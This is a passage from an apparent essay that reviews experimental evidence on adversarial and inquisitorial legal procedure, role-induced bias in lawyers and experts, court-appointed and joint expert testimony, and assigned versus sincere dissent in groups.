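Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the lawyers instead of the judge. They gave 104 first-year law students a similar case. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, had been gambling heavily together and met at a tavern. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something in his direction, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The issue was whether Adams had used more force than he needed.

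The students had five chances to buy facts about the case with points. The price rose with each purchase, and they believed that any leftover points would add to their pay. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

Half the students were advocates. Each represented one of the two men, and the researchers told them that their pay depended partly on winning. The researchers told the other half, who were neutral, to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible" and that the verdict wouldn't affect their pay. Each student also learned whether the lawyer on the other side was an advocate or neutral.

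The researchers controlled the strength of each student's case by setting the share of bought facts that favoured the client at 25%, 50% or 75%. For neutral students, this is the share that favoured one of the two parties. The averages below combine students who faced an advocate with students who faced a neutral lawyer.

| Share of facts favouring the client | Facts bought by an advocate | Facts bought by a neutral lawyer |
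|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant. Advocates searched harder than neutral lawyers when the facts were unfavorable to their client, but not otherwise. Lind and colleagues explain that a neutral lawyer can stop searching once confident about the case, while an advocate with a bad case has to continue until they have enough evidence to argue with.

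Some students had no real opponent, so the researchers matched students into pairs afterwards to see what a judge would have heard from each pair. The pairs presented between 18.1 and 20.3 distinct facts on average, with no reliable difference between opposed, neutral and mixed pairs. The two lowest averages came from pairs of advocates. Advocates left out nearly everything that hurt their clients, so their extra searching didn't give the judge more facts overall.

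The balance of the facts did change, as the next table shows. The first number in each cell is the share of facts favouring one party. In mixed pairs, that party is the advocate's client.

| Pair of lawyers | Found 50–50 | Found 25–75 | Found 75–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | about 50–50 | 25–75 | 75–25 |
| One advocate, one neutral lawyer | 60–40 | 33–67 | 88–12 |
| Two advocates | about 50–50 | 36–64 | 64–36 |

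(For pairs of the same kind, the last column is the mirror image of the one before it.)

A rough calculation shows how a 25–75 balance of facts becomes 36–64. When facing another advocate, a student with 25% favourable facts bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 6.9 helped the client. A student with 75% favourable facts bought 17, of which about 12.8 helped. If both passed on only the helpful facts, the judge would hear 6.9 against 12.8, a balance of 35–65. If both had bought 27.5, the balance would have stayed at 25–75. The shift therefore depends both on the weaker side buying more and on the stronger side buying less.

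Lind and colleagues described the shift as a systematic bias in favour of the underdog. They also thought this bias protected against sampling error, the risk that the facts the lawyers happen to find don't represent all the facts of the case. Opposed advocates reduce this error, while neutral lawyers pass it on to the judge unchanged. But when the facts are representative, the bias makes the stronger party's case look weaker than it should.

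Suppose the lawyers find facts that split 25–75. If the full set of facts is 50–50, neutral lawyers mislead the judge by 25 percentage points and opposed advocates by 14. If the full set is 25–75, neutral lawyers are exactly right and opposed advocates are off by 11. If it is 10–90, neutral lawyers are off by 15 and opposed advocates by 26. So opposed advocates give the more accurate picture only if the underdog's true share is above about 30%.

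The experiment couldn't show how often that would be the case, because the researchers set the balance themselves and had no larger set of facts to compare it with. A judge who knew that about 20 facts is a small sample could also make this correction without advocates, by treating any lopsided result with some caution. The judge could adjust the correction to the number of facts, whereas the advocates' correction depends on how hard each of them happens to work.

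The lean towards the underdog doesn't inherently favour the prosecution or the defence, but it would usually help defendants in a court where most of them face strong evidence. Lind and colleagues thought it would suit a policy of requiring overwhelming proof before a verdict.

Pairs of one advocate and one neutral member leaned towards the advocate's client by roughly 10 percentage points, however balanced the case was. In an even case, adding one advocate to a neutral process made the judge's information less balanced, and adding a second restored the balance. Introducing opposition on only one side may therefore be worse than introducing none.

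Advocates were also slightly less one-sided when they faced another advocate. Lind and colleagues suspected that highly motivated students mistook some unfavourable facts for favourable ones. Diamond and Zeisel suggest instead that an advocate who expects the opponent to reveal a damaging fact may prefer to mention it first. Defence lawyers often ask their own client about a criminal record for this reason. If so, merely expecting opposition led advocates to disclose some unfavourable facts.

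Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real lawyers would search as the students did. Each student had only one case, while a busy public defender has many. Faced with bad facts, the defender might seek a plea bargain and spend the time on a more promising case. The extra searching on the underdog's behalf, the main benefit in this experiment, could then disappear or even reverse.

### Knowing what to ask

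Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, came closer to the contrast Damaska wanted. In their adversarial version, two parties controlled the development and presentation of the facts, and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the investigation, and the parties were only witnesses with a stake in the outcome. Each dispute had a party who deserved to win, "Mr. Right", and one who deserved to lose, "Mr. Wrong", so the researchers could check whether the referee had decided correctly.

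Mr. Wrong always knew a fact that would discredit his case. When Mr. Right had no idea what it was, the inquisitorial version brought out more hidden facts and gave more accurate decisions, but the adversarial version did better on both counts when he had a clue to it.

A likely explanation is that the questioner needs to know roughly where to look. A clue lets Mr. Right go straight to the weak point, which an investigating referee may never ask about. Without one, he is no better placed than the referee and may be worse at open-ended questioning. Mr. Right wanted to win just as much with or without a clue, so if this explanation is right, the adversarial version's advantage comes from letting the better-informed person ask the questions.

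Mr. Right could also share what he knows by telling the referee what to ask, without controlling the whole case. Diamond and Zeisel noted that in real adversarial and inquisitorial courts, lawyers make most of the suggestions about what evidence to present. They thought the North Carolina researchers had compared two extremes, one of them close to a parody, and that the best procedure might lie somewhere in between. Much the same criticism could apply to a referee who can't take suggestions from Mr. Right.

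Block and Parker (2000) separately studied cases in which the decisive fact never came out, in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, published in final form in 2004 as *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*. They tested Shin's argument about what an arbitrator can learn from a well-informed party's silence. The referees in the experiment didn't reason as Shin's argument described, and inquisitorial referees were more accurate than adversarial ones in these cases.

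The adversarial referees were also more inclined to divide the money at stake equally. This is understandable when neither side has proved its case, but it can lead to larger errors. Suppose that 100 is at stake and one party deserves all of it. An equal split is always wrong by 50. A referee who picks a winner and is right 60% of the time is wrong by 100 in 40% of cases, so the average error is 40. If plaintiffs and defendants deserve to win equally often, equal splits are unbiased between the two groups, even though they do nothing to identify who is right.

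Shin's argument might still work if referees received an explicit rule about the burden of proof. The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that people will work out the rule and apply it themselves.

### Two experts who disagree

A judge's ability to learn from opposed sources is easier to measure when each question has a definite answer. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, used multiple-choice mathematics problems from the SAT, a US college admissions test. The 324 participants, all students at a large public university, had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each problem. They gained 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

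A control group worked alone. In the other groups, two participants acted as experts, saw the correct answer, and each recommended an answer to the listeners. One expert gained 50 cents for each listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. The other expert had the opposite incentives. The listeners knew that the experts' interests conflicted but didn't know which expert shared their interests.

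Listeners seem to have trusted the experts when they agreed, although Boudreau and McCubbins had predicted that listeners would ignore both, since either could lie without penalty. This worked well because both experts gave the same wrong answer only twice. When both told the truth, a listener's chance of answering correctly rose by about 37 percentage points. Otherwise, competition raised it by an estimated 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval that just included zero. Competition alone didn't reliably increase listeners' earnings either.

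The researchers then added rules like those courts use. In some groups, experts paid a penalty for lying. In others, the experimenter checked their statements, either every time or half the time, and replaced any false ones with the correct answer. In others, the experts had to give a reason for the answer they recommended, and they could reply to each other over three rounds. The listeners then read a transcript.

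| What Boudreau and McCubbins added to competition | Rise in the chance of a correct answer, compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 points (not statistically significant) |
| Checks half the time | 23 points |
| Checks half the time, $2 fine if caught lying | 40 points |
| Checks half the time, $1 fine if caught lying | 46 points |
| Exchange of reasons, free | 44 points |
| Exchange of reasons, $1 each time | 43 points |
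| $1 penalty for every lie | 51 points |
| $5 penalty for every lie | 50 points |
| $15 penalty for every lie | 56 points |
| Checks every time | 54 points |

Much of this improvement comes from the penalties and checking rather than from opposition. A penalty makes both experts honest, so the second adds little to the first. Checking works because the experimenter corrects false statements. An earlier experiment by Boudreau used only one expert, who paid $2 for lying, and the experimenter always checked the expert's statements. Listeners answered 83% of the problems correctly. The figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, but it suggests that these rules can work without a second expert.

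The groups that exchanged reasons provide better evidence for opposition. In those groups, the expert who gained from wrong answers always lied and the other always told the truth, so the listeners received contradictory advice on every problem. They still did far better than people working alone. They must have learned something from the reasons, because they could have learned nothing from the conflicting answers of two unknown experts alone.

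Mathematics is a favourable subject for this, because a listener who can't find a solution may still be able to follow one. Competing accounts of how a stabbing happened are harder to check. The experiment also had no group that read the reasons of a single honest expert. Such an expert might have helped as much or more, since nobody would have been arguing for the wrong answer. Boudreau and McCubbins did show that reasons from opposed experts are much better than no help.

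Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) later ran a mock trial in which a plaintiff's expert and a defence expert gave scientific testimony of varying strength. Because all the participants heard a cross-examination, this design is better suited to comparing jurors within an adversarial trial than to comparing such a trial with a neutral inquiry.

### Evidence from real courts

Comparing real legal systems would avoid the artificiality of these experiments, but researchers would have no independent standard for checking whether the verdicts were correct. Shari Diamond, one of the two reviewers of Thibaut and Walker's book, later wrote of jury verdicts that "no such dependable standard exists".

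Differences in the mix of cases can also distort comparisons of error rates. Suppose that two countries each have 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, and that courts in both misjudge 2% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. One country tries all 100 cases, so its error rate is 1.6 + 4 = 5.6%. In the other, the parties settle all the easy cases and the courts try only the hard ones, so the error rate at trial is 20%. The courts are equally good, but the second country's error rate is more than three times as high. Neither figure would include unjust settlements.

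Legal systems also differ in many ways at once. Damaska lists three that affect the information a court receives. In an adversarial system, the parties can agree to leave certain facts out, each side collects its own evidence, and stricter rules exclude some relevant material. He thinks non-adversarial courts probably receive somewhat more information in total, though it may be less reliable. A difference in accuracy between two countries' courts could therefore come from their rules of evidence rather than from who questions the witnesses.

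Studying a change within one country would be more informative, but Damaska's article gives no measurements for its examples. Germany's code of criminal procedure has allowed cross-examination by the parties since 1877, but German courts still didn't use it in practice by the 1970s. In the 1960s, a Croatian court tried letting the parties question witnesses after its chief justice returned from America impressed by cross-examination. Damaska says the attempt was poorly prepared and ended in a fiasco.

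The United States came close to testing adversarial methods on scientific questions. From the late 1960s, several people proposed a "science court" to settle disputed facts that mattered for public policy, and some versions included opposed advocates and cross-examination. The Ford administration supported the idea. At a public hearing in 1976, critics objected that cross-examination would raise costs and interfere with finding the facts. Participants saw a need for a test case, but the proposal lost momentum after that year's presidential election.

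Researchers have found it easier to ask people what they think of adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. Thibaut and Walker found that students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred adversarial presentation. In two studies reported in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (2014), Sevier found that people believed the adversarial system produced less truth but more justice than the inquisitorial system. How much truth and justice they thought the adversarial system provided also depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, but their view of the inquisitorial system didn't.

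Sevier later found that people were more willing to accept a court as legitimate when its procedure suited the dispute, such as an inquisitorial procedure for a disagreement about facts. Public confidence is a good reason to care about procedure, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a losing party may accept a wrong decision after a fair hearing.

No courtroom experiment described here tested the main strengths and weaknesses that lawyers attribute to adversarial questioning. Cross-examination may expose a witness's faulty memory, but it may also, as Damaska warns, make reliable testimony look doubtful. A lawyer who prepares a witness may lead the witness to fill gaps in memory with whatever suits the lawyer's case, without either intending to deceive. Testing these effects requires witnesses who saw an event and can misremember it, but the law students in North Carolina bought ready-made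 facts, and the mathematics experts saw the right answer.

### What is left of the two premises

The premise that a motive to find fault makes people find more needs at least two qualifications. The motive has to be strong enough to make people do extra work, which the law students did only when they were losing. People also need some idea of what to look for. An opponent who is paid to win but knows nothing about what the other side is hiding may find less than a neutral investigator with full control of the questions.

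Even the extra searching by the weaker party's advocate might not require an opponent. The neutral students stopped after about 20 facts whether or not the facts were lopsided, but nobody had asked them to do anything else. Researchers could repeat the experiment with another group of neutral lawyers, who would have to buy facts until they had a fixed number for each party, then report all of them and the balance they had found. If this group found as many facts for the weaker party as the advocates did, the benefit would come from the amount of searching, not from opposition.

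Judges are best at telling who is right when they can check the reasons, as the mathematics students often could, and worst when neither side produces anything decisive and they have to interpret what the parties didn't say. Opposition is often most attractive in disputes of the second kind, because no one can settle them by checking. The experiments give little reason to expect a judge to decide such disputes well just because two people have argued.

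## How taking a side distorts judgment

People who argue for one side may come to believe in it, even when someone else chose it for them. In *The Adversarial Bias*, a review of the psychology behind American legal procedure, Simon (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role shifts people's beliefs, reading of the evidence, motivations and emotions towards that role. Researchers call the shift in belief role-induced bias. If Simon is right, a procedure that relies on opposed parties creates some bias of its own, even if it also exposes other bias.

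### Measuring the effect of a role

Researchers can measure this bias without knowing the right answer. If they randomly assign people to argue for each side, both groups should make the same predictions about the case on average. If the predictions differ, at least one group must be wrong, although researchers can't tell which from the difference alone.

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) used this method with 391 students at two leading US law schools. The students held mock Supreme Court hearings on an insider-trading case in groups of three, with one arguing for the government, one arguing for the accused trader and one playing a justice. Each student then predicted anonymously which side would win at the Supreme Court.

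Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the trader and 40% of the justices. The gap between the two sides was 30 percentage points, give or take 11. Most students had learned their role no more than about 40 minutes earlier. All three members of a group had the same reading and heard the same arguments, so different information probably doesn't explain the gap.

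In two of the six semesters, half the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points among these students and 31 points among all students, in any semester, who received their roles in class and saw no reminder. The difference was far from statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the reminder. Spamann also notes that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased.

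Taking a side can distort people's judgment even when their role doesn't involve arguing. USC Gould School of Law describes an experiment in which Simon asked people to investigate an accusation of cheating against a university student and told them to be fair and unbiased. Those who investigated for the prosecution were considerably more likely to think the student guilty than those who investigated for the defence.

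### Making the evidence fit

Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, attribute the bias to the way people build a story from conflicting evidence. They think people adjust all their beliefs about a case until they fit together. The evidence affects which conclusion looks best, but the favoured conclusion also affects how strong each piece of evidence seems. A role gives one conclusion an early advantage, and these adjustments then reinforce it.

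In the experiments, a company accused an employee called Hans of stealing money from its safe. A technician was at least 95% certain that he had seen Hans hurrying out of the accountant's office. Another witness had seen Hans shortly after the theft in a place that would have been hard to reach so quickly. Someone who starts to think Hans is innocent has to explain away the technician's testimony, and can do so by deciding that confident witnesses are often wrong.

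Engel and Glöckner tested whether taking a side distorts judgment in an experiment with 149 students. Before learning about a court case, the students rated similar evidence in unrelated stories, such as a bystander's 95% certainty about who had brought flowers for a colleague. They then acted as interns for the prosecution or the defence and spent 20 minutes outlining a speech for their side. Afterwards, they predicted how a real court had decided the case, with a €5 bonus for being right, and rated the evidence again.

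Interns for the prosecution predicted a conviction 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the defence. They also put the probability that Hans was guilty at 66% on average, compared with 50% for the defence. The next table shows how their ratings of the evidence changed, on a scale from −500 to 500.

| Role | Evidence of guilt | Evidence of innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | +10 | −125 |
| Defence | −55 | −16 |

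The interns mostly downgraded the evidence against their own side and hardly changed their opinion of the evidence for it. Once Engel and Glöckner accounted for these changes, an intern's role no longer predicted the verdict. The researchers also recorded which evidence the interns looked up while writing, and selective reading didn't explain the effect. Requiring advocates to read both sides' evidence may therefore do little to correct their judgment.

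The interns gave their second ratings after predicting the verdict, so some may have adjusted the ratings to justify their prediction. The theory allows ratings and predictions to influence each other, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

In a second experiment, 92 students had a one-in-ten chance of receiving €100 for a correct prediction. They took almost twice as long to decide, but the gap between the two roles was still 16 points, which was only marginally significant. In both experiments, the slower half of the students showed no detectable bias. Careful thought may remove the bias, or less biased people may find the case harder and take longer.

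### Having to persuade others

The pressure to persuade can produce a similar bias in people who choose their own position. In *A Recipe for Bias*, O'Brien (2009) gave 123 students a realistic police file on a killing. The early evidence pointed to Bill Briggs, who had no alibi and had been fired by the victim. Later pages raised doubts about his guilt. For example, the victim's nephew had a gambling problem and stood to inherit a fortune, and a man who didn't look like Briggs had tried to pawn items similar to those missing from the victim's home.

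O'Brien told some of the students that they would record a five-minute argument for their view of the case and other people would rate how persuasive it was. A control group read the file and answered questions. Students rated how four doubtful pieces of evidence affected their belief that Briggs was guilty, from −2 (much less certain) to 2 (much more certain). The average was −0.76 in the control group and −0.16 among those who had to persuade others, a difference of about 0.86 standard deviations. When choosing three lines of inquiry for the police to follow, the persuaders picked an average of 1.54 that focused on Briggs, compared with 1.05 in the control group.

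Two other groups also expected an interview, one about whether they had reached the right answer and one about whether they had followed good procedure. Neither differed reliably from the control group. In a second experiment with 96 people, the persuaders again chose more lines of inquiry about Briggs, and their memory of the file was more consistent with his guilt.

These results suggest that the need to convince others caused the bias, rather than the prospect of being questioned. However, the persuaders expected strangers to rate them, while the others expected to talk only to the experimenter, so some of the effect may come from a more intimidating audience. The participants were also lay people, with an average age of about 19 in the first experiment and 23 in the second. O'Brien expects trained prosecutors to be just as vulnerable, since doctors and bankers show similar biases in their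 own work, but says this needs testing.

*The Cure for Young Prosecutors' Syndrome* provides some evidence against that expectation. Wright and Levine interviewed and surveyed more than 200 state prosecutors in eight offices and found that prosecutors became more balanced with experience. Many veterans regretted how adversarial they had been early in their careers. Their accounts are a reason not to apply results from 19-year-olds directly to a senior prosecutor, but they are self-reports, and a study of expert witnesses showed that people are poor judges of their own bias.

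### Experts and the side that hires them

Expert witnesses are supposed to be impartial, whichever side pays them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether they are. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files on sex offenders. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

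Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts received free training in two standard tests of an offender's risk, then returned about three weeks later for what they thought was a large legal case. A retired lawyer posing as a representative of one side spoke to them for 15 minutes. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the case was fake.

The main test was a checklist of psychopathic traits, on which 30 is a common threshold for concern. The prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on it than the defence's experts did. The researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, and in 29% of pairs the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher. Ordinary variation would produce this less than 3% of the time. The effect was smaller on the other test, which leaves less to the expert's judgment. The differences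 in scores ranged up to 0.85 standard deviations.

When the researchers later sent the experts their scores, many still thought the problem lay with other people. Public employees blamed private practitioners, and older experts blamed younger ones. Murrie stressed that not every expert was biased, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

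In real cases, lawyers can also look for experts who already lean their way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that field studies can't show why experts tend to favour the side that hired them. Murrie and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the experts to sides, so their experiment may understate the total bias in real cases, where lawyers' choices could add to the effect of being hired.

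Later experiments have found weaker effects. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. Each participant believed they were working for the defence, for a lawyer on the prosecution's side or for the court. Credibility ratings didn't differ significantly between the three groups, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the allegation than those on the prosecution's side. In two earlier experiments, other researchers tried to induce the bias with letters from the two sides and also failed to produce it.

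The German participants had only one case summary and didn't meet a lawyer, so they may have felt less attached to a side than Murrie's experts did. Their ratings suggest that being hired by one side doesn't always change an expert's conclusion. But a judge who hears only the evidence an expert chose to emphasize could still get a distorted picture.

### Leaving neutrality to the judge

Defenders of adversarial procedure can accept most of these findings. In the adversary system that Freedman (1998) describes in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, only the arbiter has to be impartial. An advocate who believes in the case may argue it better, and O'Brien agrees that a one-sided view is not a problem while a prosecutor acts purely as an advocate. Freedman also values the system as a set of rights that protect individual dignity, so he could defend it even if it made some verdicts less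 accurate.

A further defence is that two opposite distortions may cancel out. Suppose that an offender should score 28 on the psychopathy checklist and each expert's score is off by 1.5 points in favour of their own side. The judge hears scores of 29.5 and 26.5, which average 28. Spamann's results are compatible with this, since the two sides' predictions averaged 35% and chance could explain the difference from the justices' figure of 40%.

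For the distortions to cancel, they must be equally large and the judge must give them equal weight. Engel and Glöckner's results cast doubt on the first condition, because the prosecution's interns changed their view of the evidence much more than the defence's did. The same happened in their second experiment, though not in a third with only 29 people. Murrie and colleagues had no neutral group, so the three-point gap they found could come equally from both sides or mostly from one. Pacific Standard mentions other work by the same researchers suggesting that jurors in sexual predator cases doubt the defence's experts more than the state's. If so, equally large distortions would still leave a bias towards the prosecution.

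The arbiter may not be neutral either. *Prosecuting from the bench* (Berryessa et al., 2023) argues that judges who used to be prosecutors may keep some of the bias that role induced. This doesn't apply to the many judges who have never been prosecutors, but it suggests that moving an advocate into a neutral role isn't enough to make them neutral.

### Where the distortions don't cancel

Unequal resources can leave one side's distortions largely unanswered. A study summarized by National Affairs found that many defence lawyers never opened the evidence files the prosecution shared with them. Some may have had good reasons, such as an early plea deal, but a lawyer who hasn't read the evidence can't easily correct a prosecutor's interpretation of it.

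Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, models a judge who has no preference between the parties but dislikes having a higher court reverse her decisions. Only the losing party can appeal. If she dislikes reversals enough, her judgments favour the party with more resources, presumably because a rich loser is more likely to appeal than a poor one.

Most criminal cases never reach a trial where a judge could weigh the two sides. Guilty pleas resolved 97.2% of US criminal cases in 2017, according to Race, Racism and the Law's *Prosecutorial Power and Plea-Based "Justice"* (the figure appears to cover only federal courts). Bushway, Redlich and Norris, in *An Explicit Test Of Plea Bargaining In The “Shadow Of The Trial”*, describe bargaining based on what a judge or jury would be expected to decide as the main explanation outside criminology for why some defendants get larger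 reductions than others for pleading guilty. Trials could therefore still influence plea deals, but through the parties' predictions of the outcome, which role-induced bias distorts.

Opposite biases that would cancel in an average can add up in a negotiation. Suppose a trial would bring an average fine of 50, and each side would give up 5 to avoid a trial. The prosecutor would accept 45 and the defendant would pay 55, so they can settle at 50. If each side's prediction shifts by 10 in its own favour, the prosecutor demands at least 55 and the defendant offers at most 45, so they go to trial. If the defendant can't risk a trial and accepts the prosecutor's minimum, the fine is 55, which includes part of the prosecutor's bias.

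Engel and Glöckner's third experiment tested bargaining of this kind. They told the 29 participants that predicting the verdict accurately was now in their own side's interest. The prosecution's interns still demanded much higher fines than the defence's interns offered, a difference of 1.9 standard deviations. The sample was very small, and half of the defence's interns refused to settle, but the difference remained significant without them.

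US prosecutors have almost unreviewable discretion over whom to charge and with what. In *Zeal Spillovers*, Simon and Melnikoff (2024) had lay people simulate the decision to seek an indictment and the judgments a prosecutor forms before plea negotiations. The adversarial role skewed both. Simon and Melnikoff acknowledge that a simulation differs from a prosecutor's office, but they consider it plausible that the bias leads to more indictments and harsher punishments. They point out that the usual argument for adversarial procedure barely applies here, because the prosecutor decides alone whether to seek an indictment and has far more power and information than the defence in plea negotiations.

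Prosecutors must give the defence any potentially important evidence that points to innocence. In Engel and Glöckner's study, interns for the prosecution downgraded this kind of evidence more than any other. A prosecutor who does the same could honestly decide that a witness statement isn't important enough to share. The defence might never learn of the statement, so no opponent could correct the mistake.

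Garg (2024), in *A Dynamic Theory of Prosecutorial Roles in Adversarial Trials*, proposes that prosecutors prioritize impartiality or advocacy depending on the task. This is sensible as a statement of duty, but it requires prosecutors to switch between the two. When Spamann reminded students to make such a switch, the reminder had no detectable effect.

### Court-appointed experts and joint testimony

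Some exercises work better than a reminder. Spamann cites a 1997 experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which participants wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Doing so eliminated both the bias and the failure to settle. More elaborate methods don't necessarily work better. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants use a grid to compare every piece of evidence with several competing explanations, a method developed for intelligence analysts, but it didn't make their choice of evidence significantly more balanced.

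Courts can also appoint the expert themselves, so that neither side is the expert's client. The psychopathy checklist seems well suited to this, because two experts who score the same person in research settings are within two points of each other 92% of the time. Much of the disagreement in Murrie's experiment therefore seems to come from working for one side, which a court-appointed expert would not do.

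The direct evidence for court-appointed experts is weaker. Otzipka and Volbert included participants who worked for the court, but the other groups showed no significant bias in their credibility ratings, so the study could not show whether court appointment reduces bias. Ginsburg says in *Appellate Courts and Independent Experts* that US federal trial courts' use of appointed experts has not proved controversial, which shows that lawyers accept them but not that they are accurate. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Is an adversarial justice system compatible with good science?*, the law professor Keith Findley warns against assuming that a court-appointed expert is truly neutral. The expert may favour one school of thought, and a judge who hears no other expert may not notice. Letting both parties question the expert would reduce this risk without making the expert depend on either of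 them.

In joint expert testimony, or "hot-tubbing", the parties keep their own experts, but the experts testify together. The practice began in Australia, and courts in Manchester completed a pilot in 2012 (Solon, 2012, *Experts in hot water*). The experts first write separate reports, then debate the main issues in front of the judge, who chairs the discussion. Each expert has to answer somebody who understands the subject, and the judge can compare their reasons directly. In Boudreau and McCubbins's mathematics experiment, a similar exchange of reasons helped listeners much more than conflicting answers alone.

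Joint testimony probably does less to prevent the bias that comes from being hired, because the experts have already worked for one side and written their reports. Engel and Glöckner's interns remained biased after their roles had ended, even when they could earn money only by being accurate. Researchers could compare the two remedies by repeating Murrie's experiment with files on offenders released years ago, whose later convictions are on record. Some judges would hear opposed experts in turn, others would hear opposed experts together, and others would hear a court-appointed expert. Researchers could then check the judges' own risk estimates against who had reoffended.

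## Assigned and sincere dissent in groups

People who argue for a side often come to believe in it. A devil's advocate raises a different worry, because the advocate may not believe the case and the listeners may know it. Appointing one is easy, since a committee whose members all agree can tell one of them to object. If assigned dissent works as well as real disagreement, any group can supply its own opposition. Otherwise, the group has to find somebody who actually disagrees.

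### The Church's devil's advocate

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587, according to the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). One official argued for a candidate's sainthood, and the devil's advocate, formally called the Promoter of the Faith, argued against it, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. Nemeth points out that this was only one safeguard in a process that could take decades or centuries.

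*Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (John Paul II, 1983) kept the office of Promoter of the Faith but reduced its role, although many accounts, including Nemeth's, say that the Church abolished the office that year. The Promoter now chairs a meeting of theologians, votes in it and writes a report on it, then attends the meeting of cardinals and bishops as a non-voting expert. None of these duties requires arguing against the candidate.

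Skeptic's *Advocatus Diaboli*, a review of Micah Zenko's book *Red Team*, reports that John Paul II beatified (the step before sainthood) and canonized more people in his 26 years as pope than all his predecessors combined. Zenko concludes that weakening the office of devil's advocate destroyed the integrity of the process.

The rise is weak evidence for this. The count covers John Paul II's whole papacy, which began more than four years before the reform. The reform, which responded to bishops who had asked for a simpler process, also put local bishops in charge of the inquiries and gave new officials the job of preparing each case. The Church also required fewer miracles, which could have had a large effect by itself. If each proposed miracle had a 30% chance of passing, 9% of candidates would succeed when two were required and 30% when one was, with no change to the devil's advocate. And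 since the pope alone makes the final decision, a pope who wanted more saints could have approved more under the old rules.

Even if weakening the devil's advocate's office explained the whole rise in canonizations, nobody could say how many of the extra saints were mistakes. The old devil's advocate may have blocked or delayed worthy candidates as readily as unworthy ones, in which case the office would have raised the threshold for sainthood without improving judgment. David Priess, the former US government analyst who wrote the Skeptic review, has the opposite complaint and wonders why an official whose job was to challenge miracles ever let any through.

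The Church has since used a sincere critic. When it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects he made the Church examine the evidence more carefully, but she doesn't say what it examined differently.

### The same script from different people

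Nemeth and three graduate students at Berkeley began comparing assigned and sincere critics in 1998. In their first experiment, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose compensation for pain and suffering from eight ranges, the lowest ending at $75,000 and the highest starting at $525,000. Everyone chose less than $150,000, as the researchers had expected from earlier tests. The messages participants read from the rest of their group were scripted.

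In one version, everybody agreed with the participant. In another, one member sincerely argued for high compensation. In a third, that member made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of their original position. They seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right, which is the opposite of what a committee wants from a devil's advocate. However, the case had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show which group judged it better or whether participants were wrong to defend low compensation.

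The second experiment tested whether the devil's advocate's real opinion matters. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed objections from a script. Some participants believed she was a sincere dissenter. The others knew she was a devil's advocate. Of these, some didn't know her own opinion, some knew she disagreed with her objections, and some knew she agreed with them. Everyone then proposed as many solutions as they could.

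Only participants who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and their solutions were more creative. The devil's advocate made no significant difference, regardless of what participants knew about her opinion.

The participants knew that one devil's advocate agreed with her script, but asking her to play the part still seems to have undermined the effect of her dissent. Nemeth tells Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't argue with someone who is pretending. Another possible reason is that only a person who objects without being asked shows that she thinks the objection is worth the trouble.

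Nemeth is more hopeful about a practice at Finchwood Capital, an investment firm. After choosing a stock, the firm requires a memo arguing against the choice. The memo takes several days to write, and its author has to answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. It resembles the exercise in Babcock's negotiation experiment, where people who wrote down the weaknesses of their own case lost their bias. Both exercises make people criticize their own view, so they can't dismiss the critic as someone playing a part. Nemeth gives no figures on whether the memos have improved Finchwood's investments.

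### Groups that really disagree

Nemeth's participants read scripted messages, whereas Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied real groups made up of 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organizations. They first asked each person which option he or she preferred, then formed groups of three in which either everyone preferred the same option or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also had to use a devil's advocate.

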